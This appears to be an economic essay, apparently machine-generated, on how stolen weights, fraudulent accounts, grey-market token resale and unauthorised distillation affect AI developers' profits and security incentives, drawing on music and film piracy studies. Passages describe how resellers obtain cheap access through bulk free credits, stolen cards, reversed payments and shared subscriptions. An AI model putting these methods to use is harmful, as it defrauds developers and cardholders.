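# How unauthorised use of AI models affects developers' revenue and their reasons to invest in security

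## What unauthorised use is, and whom it serves

Unauthorised use of an AI model is any use of the model, a copy of it, or its outputs that the developer has forbidden or never permitted. Examples include a spy agency running a stolen copy and a student in a blocked country paying a middleman for access. The developers concerned are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell access to their strongest models but keep the models themselves, known as closed models, on computers they control. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and most of the problem does not arise for them.

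When people use an AI model without permission, its developer often loses money, but sometimes it loses nothing and sometimes it gains. Which of these happens affects how much the developer has reason to spend on security.

### How a developer earns and spends

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer. A developer that wants to charge for a closed model therefore keeps the weights to itself and sells the model's answers.

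Developers sell access to their models in a few ways. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for limited use. Businesses more often pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Their software sends requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), and the developer bills for the tokens in each request and response. Developers also sell through cloud partners, large companies that rent out computing power and offer the models to their own clients.

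Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave outsiders their first detailed view of its accounts when it filed for a share offering in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the company's first-half revenue to metered use and subscriptions, with none from advertising. Business customers on usage-based fees supplied roughly 80% of that revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

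Computing capacity is a developer's largest expense. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. This spending covers both training and serving. The developer trains a model once, at a cost that doesn't depend on how many people use it. It then has to run the model for each request, so the serving cost, which is mostly computing power, grows with use.

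Serving tokens to customers accounts for the smaller part of Anthropic's spending on computing. Kahn puts that cost at $2.4 billion for the half-year, about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. The company's total bill for computing and infrastructure was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the remaining $6.5 billion or so presumably went on research and on training new models, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of cost.

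The 15 cents is an average, and one extra request can cost the developer much less or much more. Anthropic arranges its long-term capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and rents more expensive short-term capacity when demand exceeds it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). The company must pay for much of the long-term capacity whether or not anyone uses it, so an unauthorised request made while machines are idle costs almost nothing. At a busy hour, the same request may slow down a paying customer's work or lead the developer to rent more capacity.

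### Four forms of unauthorised use

If a model's weights are stolen or leaked, anyone with the files and enough chips can run the whole model. An employee might, for example, copy the files and sell them or post them online. Whoever runs the copy pays the serving cost. The developer receives nothing from these users and spends nothing on them, so it loses revenue only through sales that no longer happen. It also can't see what they ask, cut off their access or get the copy back.

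Someone who obtains an account by fraud or theft uses the developer's own servers. Suppose a thief finds a company's API key, the secret string of characters that identifies the company's software to the developer, and runs up a $5,000 bill over a weekend. The developer bears the cost of serving the requests as they come in. If the company pays the bill, the company is the victim and the developer has in effect made a sale. If the developer waives the bill, it has supplied the computing for free. Fraud at sign-up can also leave the developer with the cost, because there is no third party to bill. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) names educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations as the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. If such an account comes with free credit, the developer pays for everything the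 fraudster does with it.

Grey-market resale means selling access through accounts whose terms forbid it, often to users in blocked countries. For example, a programmer in a blocked country pays a reseller in local currency, and the reseller sends the request from an account in a permitted country and returns the answer. In the simplest case, the reseller pays the developer's full price, so the developer recovers its serving cost and makes its usual profit, though from a customer its terms exclude. A reseller can instead share one flat-fee subscription among so many heavy users that serving them costs more than the fee. Resellers may also use fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic found of the services that resell Claude at scale, and the developer may never receive payment for some of those accounts.

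Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. It is common and mostly legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes unauthorised use when an outsider does it without permission. A firm might send a hundred thousand programming problems to a rival's model, store the answers and train its own model on them. The firm hasn't broken into any system and may have paid for every token, but it has breached its contract with the rival. A 2024 version of Anthropic's customer terms, for example, barred customers from using its services to train competing models without express approval.

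While a firm is collecting a model's answers for distillation, the developer bears the cost of serving them and receives whatever the firm's accounts pay, which may be the full price or nothing. Once the copy exists, the firm runs it on its own machines at its own expense, and the developer gets no share of what it earns. Unlike stolen weights, which are the model itself, the copy is an imitation based on what the firm thought to ask about, and it is usually weaker than the original.

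In practice, the forms of unauthorised use overlap. Anthropic describes laboratories that reached Claude through resellers, who used fraudulent accounts and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. A developer looking at that traffic would struggle to tell which requests were helping a competitor.

Developers are sometimes paid for use they forbid, because some customers open an account honestly, pay in full and then ask for something the rules ban. Anthropic estimated that customers it found breaking its usage policies or commercial terms generated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, based on the $33.2 billion in revenue that EconoTimes reports for the period. The estimate is a loose guide to what unauthorised use brings in. It appears to count everything those customers paid, including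 for permitted requests, and it leaves out anyone the company failed to catch.

### The served and the unserved market

A developer's served market consists of the customers it is willing and legally able to sell to. The unserved market is everyone else: people the developer turns away, people the law forbids it to supply, and people who would never buy from it.

The mildest example is a programmer who wants help with code and would gladly pay the normal price, but lives in a country where the developer's own rule, or a government's, prevents the sale. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that firms from restricted regions still used the company's services, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

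Developers deny criminals access because of what they want to use the model for. Someone who wants ten thousand convincing letters from a fake bank may live in a country the developer serves and have a valid credit card, but the developer will still close the account when it notices the fraud.

A foreign intelligence service is even less likely than either to become a customer. The developer would refuse to sell to it, and the developer's government would probably forbid the sale, but the service might not want to buy access anyway. Every question it sent would pass through the computers of a foreign company, whose staff could read it. A stolen copy running on the service's own machines would keep those questions private, so even generous ordinary access would be a poor substitute.

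Some unauthorised users are also in the served market. For example, a design studio in Manchester might buy cut-price access from a reseller even though it could subscribe tomorrow. How someone got access does not show which market they belong to, because both the studio and the intelligence service could download leaked weights from a public website.

### Two answers about the developer's loss

One view of how unauthorised use affects profit is that every use is a lost sale, so the developer loses the amount of use multiplied by its price. The opposite view is that users who could never have been customers cost the developer nothing. An intelligence service that runs stolen weights on its own computers takes away no sale, because no sale was possible, and it uses none of the developer's machines.

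The disagreement is largely about the displacement rate, meaning the share of unauthorised use that people would otherwise have bought from the developer. The rate ranges from zero, for users who could never have been customers, to 100%, if every use is a lost sale. The studio in Manchester is near the top of that range and the intelligence service is at the bottom, so a single figure for all unauthorised use would not mean much.

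Both answers are incomplete. Counting every use as a lost sale ignores the resellers who pay. Use by people who could never have been customers still has a serving cost, because a thief on a hijacked account takes up computing time. Distillation is a stronger reason to doubt that the unserved market is harmless to revenue. A laboratory in a blocked country could not have bought access legally, but the model it trains may win customers in countries where the developer sells.

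### Private and external loss

The private loss from a security failure is the harm to the developer, such as lost sales, unpaid computing, legal costs and a damaged reputation. The external loss is the harm to anyone else. If a gang uses a stolen model to write letters that trick a pensioner out of her savings, those savings are an external loss. The developer may suffer some bad publicity, or nothing if nobody traces the letters to its model.

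AI misuse causes losses to people other than the developers, though the total is hard to estimate. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that people already use AI systems for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, and that state-associated groups use them in cyber operations. It also finds little systematic data on how common or severe the criminal uses are. Some of this misuse involves models that anyone may download, so it does not depend on a security failure. Copies made without permission could add to the misuse. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that block help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because whoever trains the copy decides what it is trained to refuse.

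A company that considers only its own finances will spend money to prevent private losses but not external ones. In a hypothetical case, a $10 million security measure would prevent a theft that would otherwise cost the developer $2 million and the public $200 million. The developer would lose $8 million by paying for the measure, even though society as a whole would gain $192 million.

Developers and governments exclude many users in the unserved market because they expect them to do harm. If the claim that this market costs developers nothing is right, criminals and intelligence services, who may do the most damage to other people, are also the users whose access takes the least revenue from the developer. Lost sales would give it a reason to pursue the studio in Manchester but hardly any to keep out the spies. When paying customers break the rules, the developer's revenue can even be a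 reason not to enforce them. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement might affect its revenue and growth, as EconoTimes reports, without putting a figure on the effect.

Not all developers are run solely for profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This duty gives directors grounds to spend on preventing losses to people outside the company, but does not specify the amount, which could be large. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of model weights from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the most capable states. A developer that pays for SL5 protects its weights against thieves who would never have been its customers.

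## When an unauthorised user is a lost customer

The effect of unauthorised use on a developer's profit is the difference between what the developer earned and what it would have earned without that use. Multiplying the amount of unauthorised use by the list price rarely gives the developer's actual loss.

In 2010, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised estimates of losses from pirated goods because they counted each copy as one lost sale. Someone who pays $2 for a counterfeit DVD might not have paid $20 for a real one.

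### From use to profit

The change in a developer's profit has four parts:

*Change in profit = margin on use that someone pays for − serving cost of use that nobody pays for − margin on displaced sales − later losses from lower prices and stronger competition*

Each displaced sale reduces the developer's profit by its margin, which is the price minus the serving cost, because the developer no longer has to serve the customer who left. Later effects sometimes add to profit.

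Suppose an invented developer finds a year's unauthorised use worth $370 million at its list price, divided among its users like this:

| Users | Use at list price | Displacement rate | Displaced sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the served market | $50m | 60% | $30m |
| People in a blocked country | $300m | 0% | $0 |
| Criminals | $20m | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $370m | 8% | $30m |

The rate for the served market is below 100% partly because people use more when the price is lower. A studio that gets access at a third of the list price will send requests it would not have sent at full price.

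This developer spends half of its list price on serving. If all the unauthorised use ran on stolen weights, the developer would lose only $15 million, its margin on $30 million of displaced sales. Multiplying use by price gives $370 million, almost 25 times as much.

Now suppose the same people reach the model through the developer's own servers, and 40% of the use is never paid for because the accounts are stolen or fraudulent. The other 60% brings in $222 million at list price, and half of that, $111 million, is margin. The unpaid use costs $74 million to serve. After subtracting that cost and the $15 million of lost margin, the developer is $22 million better off than if none of these people had used its model.

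The general rule is short. Let *V* be the value of the use at list price, *u* the share that nobody pays for, *c* the serving cost per dollar of list price, and *D* the displaced sales at list price. Leaving out later effects, use on the developer's servers changes its profit by

*V*(1 − *c* − *u*) − (1 − *c*)*D*

With stolen weights, the only remaining term is −(1 − *c*)*D*, a loss to the developer. The developer loses money from use on its own servers when the unpaid share *u* exceeds (1 − *c*)(1 − *D*/*V*), about 46% in this example.

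The serving cost has a large effect on these results, and it depends on how busy the machines are. At the extreme, when every machine is in use, an unauthorised request displaces one that a waiting customer would have paid for, so it costs the developer the full list price. The table below changes only the serving cost in the example. The 15 cents is close to the average that Kahn reports for Anthropic.

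| Serving cost per dollar of list price | Stolen weights | Developer's servers, 40% unpaid | Break-even unpaid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents (idle machines) | −$30m | +$192m | 92% |
| 15 cents | −$25.5m | +$141m | 78% |
| 50 cents | −$15m | +$22m | 46% |
| $1 (every machine busy) | $0 | −$148m | 0% |

When serving a model costs little, the developer loses more profit on each customer who switches to a stolen copy, but loses less to account abuse. When its servers are full, stolen weights do less damage because customers who leave free up machines for others in the queue, while account abuse does more because every unpaid request displaces a paid one. A developer that is short of chips therefore has much more reason to worry about hijacked accounts than one with spare machines.

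The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the blocked country's displacement rate is zero. Users there are the largest group, so even a small error in their rate can matter more than a large error in the rate for the users who look most like lost customers. If the served market's rate were 70% instead of 60%, displaced sales would rise by only $5 million. If the blocked country's rate were 10% instead of zero, perhaps because multinational firms would otherwise have given the work to staff in permitted countries, displaced sales would double to $60 million, and the loss from stolen weights would also double.

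The example assumes that all paying users pay list price, which many resellers avoid paying. It also sets later effects to zero, though they could be larger than everything else in the calculation. For instance, a cheap imitation of the model might force the developer to cut its prices for all its customers. But economists who studied photocopiers and software found reasons why copying might later raise the seller's profit.

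### How copying can help a seller

A word processor is more useful if colleagues use the same one, because they can exchange files and teach each other how it works. Economists call this a network effect. *Software Piracy* (Conner and Rumelt, 1991) models a software company whose program is worth more to paying customers when more people use it, including pirates. In some circumstances the company earns most by leaving its program unprotected, even when piracy is widespread, and it may also charge a lower price. Without the network effect, stronger protection raises profit in the model.

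Even competing software firms may choose to sell without protection. Banerjee, an economist at Bond University in Australia, cites a result by Shy and Thisse (1999) in which all the firms do so when network effects are strong enough.

*A Network Effects Perspective on Software Piracy* adds two ways a publisher might profit from tolerating copies. People used to a program find it hard to switch, so the publisher can later threaten to sue them and charge more than the market price for a licence. Free copies also keep users away from competing programs, much as selling below cost would.

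AI models have some of these effects. People learn how to phrase requests for a particular model, and programmers build tools around its API. But a developer pays to serve every request, whereas a pirated copy of a word processor costs its publisher nothing to run, so if one pirate in ten eventually buys the program, that sale is a gain. Suppose ten people each use $1,000 worth of a model in a year through hijacked accounts, and serving them costs the developer half the list price, or $5,000 in total. If one of them then becomes a customer who spends $1,000 a year, the developer earns a margin of $500 a year and needs ten years to recover the $5,000.

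Stolen weights are closer to pirated software, because the thief pays for the computing. However, someone with a working copy has little reason to become a customer until the developer releases a clearly better model. In a blocked country, users can't become customers while the ban lasts, so the developer can't earn revenue from their loyalty. The developer can still benefit if these users would otherwise have paid a local competitor. That benefit disappears if the competitor is the unauthorised user and is collecting outputs to train its own model.

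Copying might also increase sales by letting people sample music before they buy it. People often can't tell how much they will like music until they have listened to it for a while. Rob and Waldfogel (2004), in *Piracy on the High C's*, asked 92 students at the University of Pennsylvania what they would have paid for their albums when they got them and what they would pay now. The answers had a correlation of only about 0.6, so the students had often guessed wrong. Free copies could help people find music worth buying, but they could also put people off albums they would otherwise have bought. The average album in the survey was worth nearly $16 to its owner at first and $13.39 later.

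A developer that wants people to sample its model can offer a free trial, limit how much each person uses and restrict the trial to countries where it sells. In those countries, unauthorised use adds little to the sampling a trial already allows. A thief with a company's API key is also unlikely to stop at a sample, and every further request uses computing time. Weights that leak onto a public website are closer to the music case, since people can try the model at their own expense, but they can then keep using it indefinitely.

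The oldest of these arguments comes from research on photocopying. In *Copying and Indirect Appropriability*, Liebowitz (1985) argued that unauthorised copying need not harm the owner and may even help. A university library will pay more for a journal if its readers can copy articles from it, so a publisher can recover some of the value of the copies by charging libraries more. Liebowitz tested the idea with data on 80 economics journals. According to Rob and Waldfogel, he found that publishers raised their prices to libraries as they lost individual subscribers because of photocopying.

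Besen and Kirby (1989), in *Private Copying, Appropriability, and Optimal Copying Royalties*, argue that sellers can recover the value of copies through the price of originals only if demand for originals reflects the value people place on the copies. The seller must also be able to charge more to buyers whose originals get copied. Libraries were easy to identify, but a music company can't tell which buyer of a CD will share it with a million strangers, so it can't charge that person more. Liebowitz later accepted some of the blame for a series of articles that had stretched the early work into a general case for copying.

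Metered access to an AI model meets the condition almost perfectly. If a reseller pays the full price per token, the developer already charges for what every hidden user behind the account consumes. Flat-fee subscriptions don't work this way. Suppose forty people share a plan that costs $200 a month, and each uses $20 worth of computing a month. The developer spends $800 to earn $200, whereas forty people reading one library's copy of a journal would have cost its publisher nothing extra. To recover the money, the developer would have to identify shared accounts and charge them more, but once it had identified them, it could close them instead. When weights are stolen, there is no original sale, so the developer has no buyer to charge for the copies.

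### Displacement in music and film

Nobody has measured the displacement rate for AI models as economists have for songs and films. Measuring it is hard even for songs, because people who love music tend to both buy and download a lot of it. A survey that only compares downloaders with everyone else can therefore make piracy look harmless, or even good for sales, when it isn't.

Rob and Waldfogel surveyed 412 students at four American universities in 2003 and 2004 about the albums they had bought and downloaded. After adjusting for income, interest in music and other differences, they found that each album downloaded in the past year was associated with about 0.2 fewer purchases. That figure may be too low, because the survey could not fully measure how keen each student was on music. They therefore also compared students by university and internet connection, which affect how easily students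 can download but should have less to do with their taste in music. These estimates ranged from 0.25 to 1.47 lost sales per download and were much less precise.

A displacement rate as low as 0.2 is believable because the students valued the albums they had downloaded at a third to a half less than the ones they had bought, so they would not have paid for at least some of the downloads. Even at that rate, a seller can lose a lot of money if people download enough. The published version, Rob and Waldfogel (2006), estimates that downloading cut Pennsylvania undergraduates' spending on recent hit albums from $126 to $101 each, while giving them benefits worth $70.

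*The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, 2007) used download records rather than surveys. It matched 1.75 million downloads from two file-sharing servers in late 2002 to the weekly American sales of 680 albums. A popular album will have many downloads and many sales in the same week, so the correlation alone can't show whether one causes the other. To test for a causal effect, the study used German school holidays. German teenagers at home shared more files, which made downloading faster for Americans, but their holidays had no obvious connection to record sales in the United States.

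Album sales were not measurably lower in the weeks when the holidays made albums easier to download. Even the least precise estimate ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums in 2002, which is 3% of that year's sales and less than a third of the drop in sales from 2001.

The result is still disputed. Rob and Waldfogel had pointed out, about an earlier version, that a music file lasts for years, so a download might replace a purchase the user would have made much later. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, note that most of the later research found that piracy harms music sales. Liebowitz's early work had suggested that copying could help publishers, but in 2008 he concluded that file sharing appeared to have caused the entire decline in record sales since 1998 (Technology Policy Institute, *The Truth About Piracy*). Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016), in *The effect of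 file sharing on record sales, revisited*, responded to Liebowitz's criticism and maintained that piracy contributed to the decline but was not its main cause.

Much of this dispute concerns the total damage to the industry rather than the displacement rate. People downloaded billions of songs a year, so the industry could have lost a great deal even if only a tiny fraction of those downloads replaced a purchase. In that case, counting every download as a lost sale would have greatly overstated the loss.

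Displacement rates also differ between products. For the European Commission report *Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU*, van der Ende, Poort and colleagues (2015) surveyed nearly 30,000 internet users in six countries. They found no statistically robust displacement for music, books, games, or films and television taken together, but noted that this did not prove there was none. For recent hit films, however, they found that every ten illegal viewings replaced four legal ones, or two when it was a second viewing of the same film. These estimates came from asking people how they had watched each of 100 hit films, which let the researchers compare the same person's habits across different years.

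Only 21% of the illegal viewers in the European survey would have paid the market price for the last film or programme they had watched illegally, compared with 51% for music and 66% for books. People seem to treat a film they are eager to see differently from one they happen to come across, and the same is probably true of AI models. A programmer in the served market who uses a stolen copy of the newest model for paid work would probably have been a customer otherwise, while someone playing with a two-year-old leaked model probably wouldn't have been.

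The survey's oddest result was that illegal downloads of games seemed to go with higher sales. Van der Ende and colleagues suggest that games companies may have learned to turn illegal players into paying ones by selling them bonuses and extra levels. That works only if a company is willing to sell to the people who copied its product. An AI developer could try this with the design studio in Manchester, but not with a firm in a country where the developer refuses to do business.

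Another way to estimate displacement is to see whether people start paying when pirated copies are removed. In January 2012 the US Department of Justice shut down Megaupload, a site used mainly to download and stream pirated films. Danaher and Smith collected weekly figures for digital sales and rentals from three major studios in 12 countries. In Spain, nearly 17% of internet users had visited Megaupload or its sister site the month before the shutdown, compared with just under 2% in the United States. If piracy had been displacing sales, the shutdown should have raised sales most in countries where more people used the sites, such as Spain.

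For every extra percentage point of a country's internet users who had visited the sites, digital sales after the shutdown were 2.5% to 3.3% higher than they would otherwise have been. Across all 12 countries, the studios' digital revenue rose by 6.5% to 8.5% over the following 18 weeks. The economists found no such pattern in the same months a year later, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

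That is a worthwhile gain for the studios, but it came from a small part of the audience. The studios made between 53,500 and 66,400 extra sales and rentals a week. The two sites had drawn about 24 million monthly visitors in the 12 countries, so the studios gained roughly one transaction a week for every 400 visitors. The true number is higher, because the data leave out DVDs, cinema tickets and all the other studios. Presumably, many visitors moved to other pirate sites or watched something else.

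When a developer cuts off a group of unauthorised users, some may subscribe, but they can also turn to a rival's service or to a model that anyone may download for free. A programmer who wants working code has more alternatives than a film fan who wants one particular film. The better the free models become, the fewer of these users the developer will win.

AI developers also depend far more on business customers than music and film companies did. A large company risks a lawsuit if it runs its software on stolen weights, and it exposes its data if it sends requests through an unknown reseller. These risks should keep unauthorised use by large companies low. But those that did it anyway would probably need the model and be able to pay for it, so their displacement rate could be well above that of students who downloaded albums illegally.

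### NBC's withdrawal from iTunes

Most piracy research concerns goods that people could have bought legally. But much of the unauthorised use of AI models comes from places where the developer won't sell. The closest parallel in this research is a 2007 dispute between the American television network NBC and Apple, which sold programmes through its iTunes store.

Apple charged the same price for almost every episode, and NBC wanted more freedom to set its own prices. When the talks failed, NBC, which reportedly supplied 40% of the video on iTunes, announced that it would withdraw from the store. Apple removed NBC's older programmes on 1 December 2007. People who had been buying them there could still buy DVDs or download pirated copies.

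Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010) used the withdrawal to measure how piracy changes when a seller leaves a market, in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*. They tracked daily downloads of about 6,000 episodes for two weeks before and two weeks after the withdrawal. The downloads were made through Mininova, then the most popular index of files for BitTorrent, a system for sharing files between users' computers. ABC, CBS and Fox had kept their programmes on iTunes, so the economists used the change in piracy of those programmes to estimate how piracy of NBC's would have changed if it had stayed.

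Piracy of NBC's programmes and of the other networks' had moved together before 1 December. Afterwards, NBC's rose by 11.4% more than the others', though this estimate is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 19.4%). But when Danaher and colleagues repeated the comparison for the same weeks of 2008, when nothing changed on iTunes, they found no significant difference between the networks. Whole seasons of less popular NBC series, such as *Xena: Warrior Princess*, also appeared on Mininova for the first time just after the withdrawal, while no new episodes from the other networks appeared in those weeks.

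The increase was about 48,000 pirated downloads a day, about twice the roughly 23,000 episodes a day that NBC had been selling on iTunes. Even if all those customers had turned to piracy, they must have downloaded more than they used to buy, or other people must have contributed to the increase.

Danaher and colleagues attribute this to the kind of effort piracy requires. Someone who has never used BitTorrent has to learn how it works and perhaps overcome some guilt, but only once. After that, each extra episode is free and takes little trouble, so a person who used to buy three episodes a week might now download six. If each download had required new effort or carried new risk, people would have been more likely to download fewer episodes than they had bought. The explanation fits the numbers, but the confidence interval for the increase runs from 13,500 to 77,400 downloads a day. The lower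 end is below NBC's former sales, so the economists could not be certain that piracy had grown by more than the sales it replaced.

NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008. If the viewers who had left were choosing between iTunes and piracy every week, piracy should have fallen by about as much as it had risen. The estimated fall was 7.7%, which was not statistically significant. That could mean that people who had learned to pirate kept doing it. But the estimate may also tell us very little, because NBC came back just as the new television season was starting, when interest in older episodes fluctuates.

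The NBC case shows that a displacement rate depends on what one assumes would have happened otherwise. If NBC had stayed on iTunes, up to 23,000 of the 48,000 extra downloads a day, or 48%, could have been iTunes sales instead. Once NBC had left, none of the downloads displaced an iTunes sale, because there were no such sales to displace. NBC lost that money by choosing to leave, and would have lost it even without BitTorrent.

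The worked example uses zero for the blocked country for the same reason. While a ban is in force, the developer's lost revenue from that country is a cost of the ban, not of theft, and stronger security would not bring it back. The firms that bought Claude through foreign subsidiaries, before Anthropic closed that route to Chinese-owned companies, are in much the same position as NBC's iTunes customers. Anthropic had already given up the business of any that now use resellers.

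NBC still sold DVDs, and pirated copies might have reduced those sales. Danaher and colleagues found no change in the Amazon sales rank of NBC's box sets after the withdrawal, relative to other networks', so few iTunes customers seem to have switched to discs. Perhaps more would have switched if they had not been able to download the episodes for free, but the data can't show that. This complication doesn't arise for a developer that sells nothing in a country, because it has no sales there to lose.

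If a ban ends, however, the habits people formed during it can still affect sales. Suppose a developer stays out of a country for three years and then gets permission to sell there. Programmers who have spent those years with a reseller will already have working accounts, payment arrangements and software. The developer would have to win them back, and if NBC's experience is a guide, it might recover fewer customers than it expected. Sales it fails to make after its return would be a loss from unauthorised use, and the displacement rate for that country would no longer be zero.

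The habit of unauthorised use might also spread to other sellers' products. Piracy of the other networks' programmes rose by 5.8% after NBC left, perhaps because viewers who had learned to use BitTorrent for NBC's programmes then downloaded ABC's. Danaher and colleagues treat this only as a possibility, with good reason, because piracy of those programmes also rose in the same weeks of the following year. If the effect is real, one AI developer's ban could reduce another developer's sales. A customer who goes to a reseller for an unavailable model may find that the same reseller offers another developer's model for less than the official price.

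Experiments in the other direction support the idea that legal supply draws people away from piracy. MESA's *STREAMING SHARING STEALING* (2016), the slides from a talk to the entertainment industry, lists several by the same group of researchers. Piracy of ABC's programmes fell by 18% when the network put them on the streaming site Hulu in 2009. When a film studio released older films on iTunes in 2012, piracy of those films fell by 6.5%. Every ten days of delay between a film's DVD release in America and its release abroad reduced sales by 2% to 3%. Studios planned to sell to those foreign viewers eventually. A developer runs a similar risk when it launches a model late in a country where it intends to sell, but not in a country it has ruled out.

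The size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI models. An NBC episode on BitTorrent was free and often as good as the one on iTunes. People in a blocked country who want to use an AI model usually have to pay a reseller, trust it with their data and risk losing their account without warning. Those who run stolen weights need expensive chips. These expenses and risks give less reason to expect unauthorised use after a ban to be double the developer's former sales, unless resellers charge so little that their customers hardly notice the price.

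## Resold and stolen access in countries where the model is not sold

In China, where Anthropic does not sell Claude, some resellers offer it for a tenth of the official price or less. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building are in this business, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) reports that such resellers advertise openly on sites such as the shopping platform Taobao and take payment through WeChat and Alipay.

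Nobody has a good count of them. The Korean columnist 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, relays The Information's estimate of thousands to tens of thousands.

### Prices and buyers

The fullest account of the market is *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. Qian puts the usual price at about 1 yuan (roughly 14 cents) for tokens that Anthropic sells for $1, and the usual discount at 70% to 90%.

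Some resellers charge much less. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) tracked 49 resellers for Vectoral, a security company, and the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94% to 98%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or less than 2 cents per dollar of tokens.

Most buyers seem to be ordinary users. Qian lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, along with companies that send internal work through resellers. Chinese engineers and academics prefer Claude to domestic models for writing code and are keen to try new versions, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026).

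Academic use can be traced because researchers often publish their code. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at papers from two large AI conferences held in 2024. They found 92 projects whose code called a commercial model, and 21 of those used at least one unofficial reseller.

Other buyers use resold access to do a lot of harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that got access to Claude through resellers and used it to pose as thousands of different people on more than 20 dating apps the studio ran. At least 25,000 users talked to these invented people within two weeks. If the resellers' accounts were paid for, Anthropic earned money from a scheme that harmed the apps' users.

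### How resellers can charge so little

Resellers have several ways to get tokens cheaply, and they affect the developer very differently.

The simplest method is to resell free credit. Anthropic gives new users $5 of credit to try its API, and resellers collect these credits in bulk and sell them. The developer receives nothing and pays for the computing. Stolen payment cards have the same result, because the real cardholder disputes the charge and the bank takes the money back, usually charging a fee as well. Lenhard also describes buyers who pay with their own cards and reverse the payment after using the tokens. Qian could not establish how much of the market depends on stolen cards.

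Resold flat-rate subscriptions bring the developer some money. A reseller can buy Anthropic's $200 monthly plan and divide it among dozens of people, each with an hourly limit. Developers can offer generous plans partly because most subscribers use far less than their full allowance, but a reseller has a strong incentive to use all of it. Some resellers also sell allowance that other subscribers have paid for and left unused. The developer already has the fee for that allowance but must serve extra requests.

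Other accounts come with discounts meant for companies or universities, so the developer is paid, but less than usual. IANS reports that some resellers have business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services. If they pay their bills, the developer makes its normal profit.

The table shows how $1 of tokens at list price changes the developer's profit in each case. It assumes a serving cost of 15 cents, Kahn's average for Anthropic. The size of the discount and the amount of use on the shared plan are invented.

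| Where the reseller gets the tokens | Developer receives | Serving cost | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free credit | $0 | 15 cents | −15 cents |
| Stolen card or reversed payment | $0 | 15 cents | −15 cents |
| $200 plan used for $2,000 of tokens | 10 cents | 15 cents | −5 cents |
| Account with a 50% discount | 50 cents | 15 cents | +35 cents |
| Business contract at list price | $1 | 15 cents | +85 cents |
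| Another company's model under a false name | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A reseller's price limits how much the developer can earn from the tokens it resells. If a reseller charges 14 cents for $1 of tokens and has no other income, it can't pay the developer more than 14 cents on average without losing money. Those 14 cents are slightly less than the 15 cents it costs to serve the tokens.

The hypothetical blocked country in the previous section used $300 million worth of the model at list price, which cost $45 million to serve. In that example, the developer collected list price on 60% of the use and made a profit of $135 million. If resellers charged 14 cents on the dollar, they could pay the developer at most $42 million. The profit therefore mostly disappears at the prices Qian found, and becomes a clear loss at the prices of Lenhard's cheapest resellers.

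A reseller can pay the developer more if it earns money in another way, such as selling its users' logs. Every question and answer passes through its servers, and records of programmers solving real problems are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers have said that resellers offer cheap tokens only to attract customers and make their profit from the logs. In May 2026 Qian considered it unproven that resellers were systematically selling logs. According to 안, who works with another of the companies Anthropic accused, Anthropic reported in September that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had bought conversations with Claude that came from resellers.

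Suppose a reseller earns 30 cents from selling the logs for each dollar of tokens. It could then charge its customers 14 cents, pay the developer 40 cents and still make a profit. The developer would earn 25 cents on tokens that seemed to have been sold at a large loss. The trade in logs may therefore increase the developer's revenue in the short run, though it also helps competitors train their models.

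Resellers can also raise their customers' bills. Some may overstate how many tokens a customer used, which does not affect the developer. Others accidentally make customers use more full-price tokens for the same task by repeatedly switching between accounts. A developer normally charges much less for text that its model has just processed, because it can reuse the earlier work, but switching accounts loses this saving. The developer then has to do more computing, whether or not anyone pays for it.

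### Requests that never reach the model

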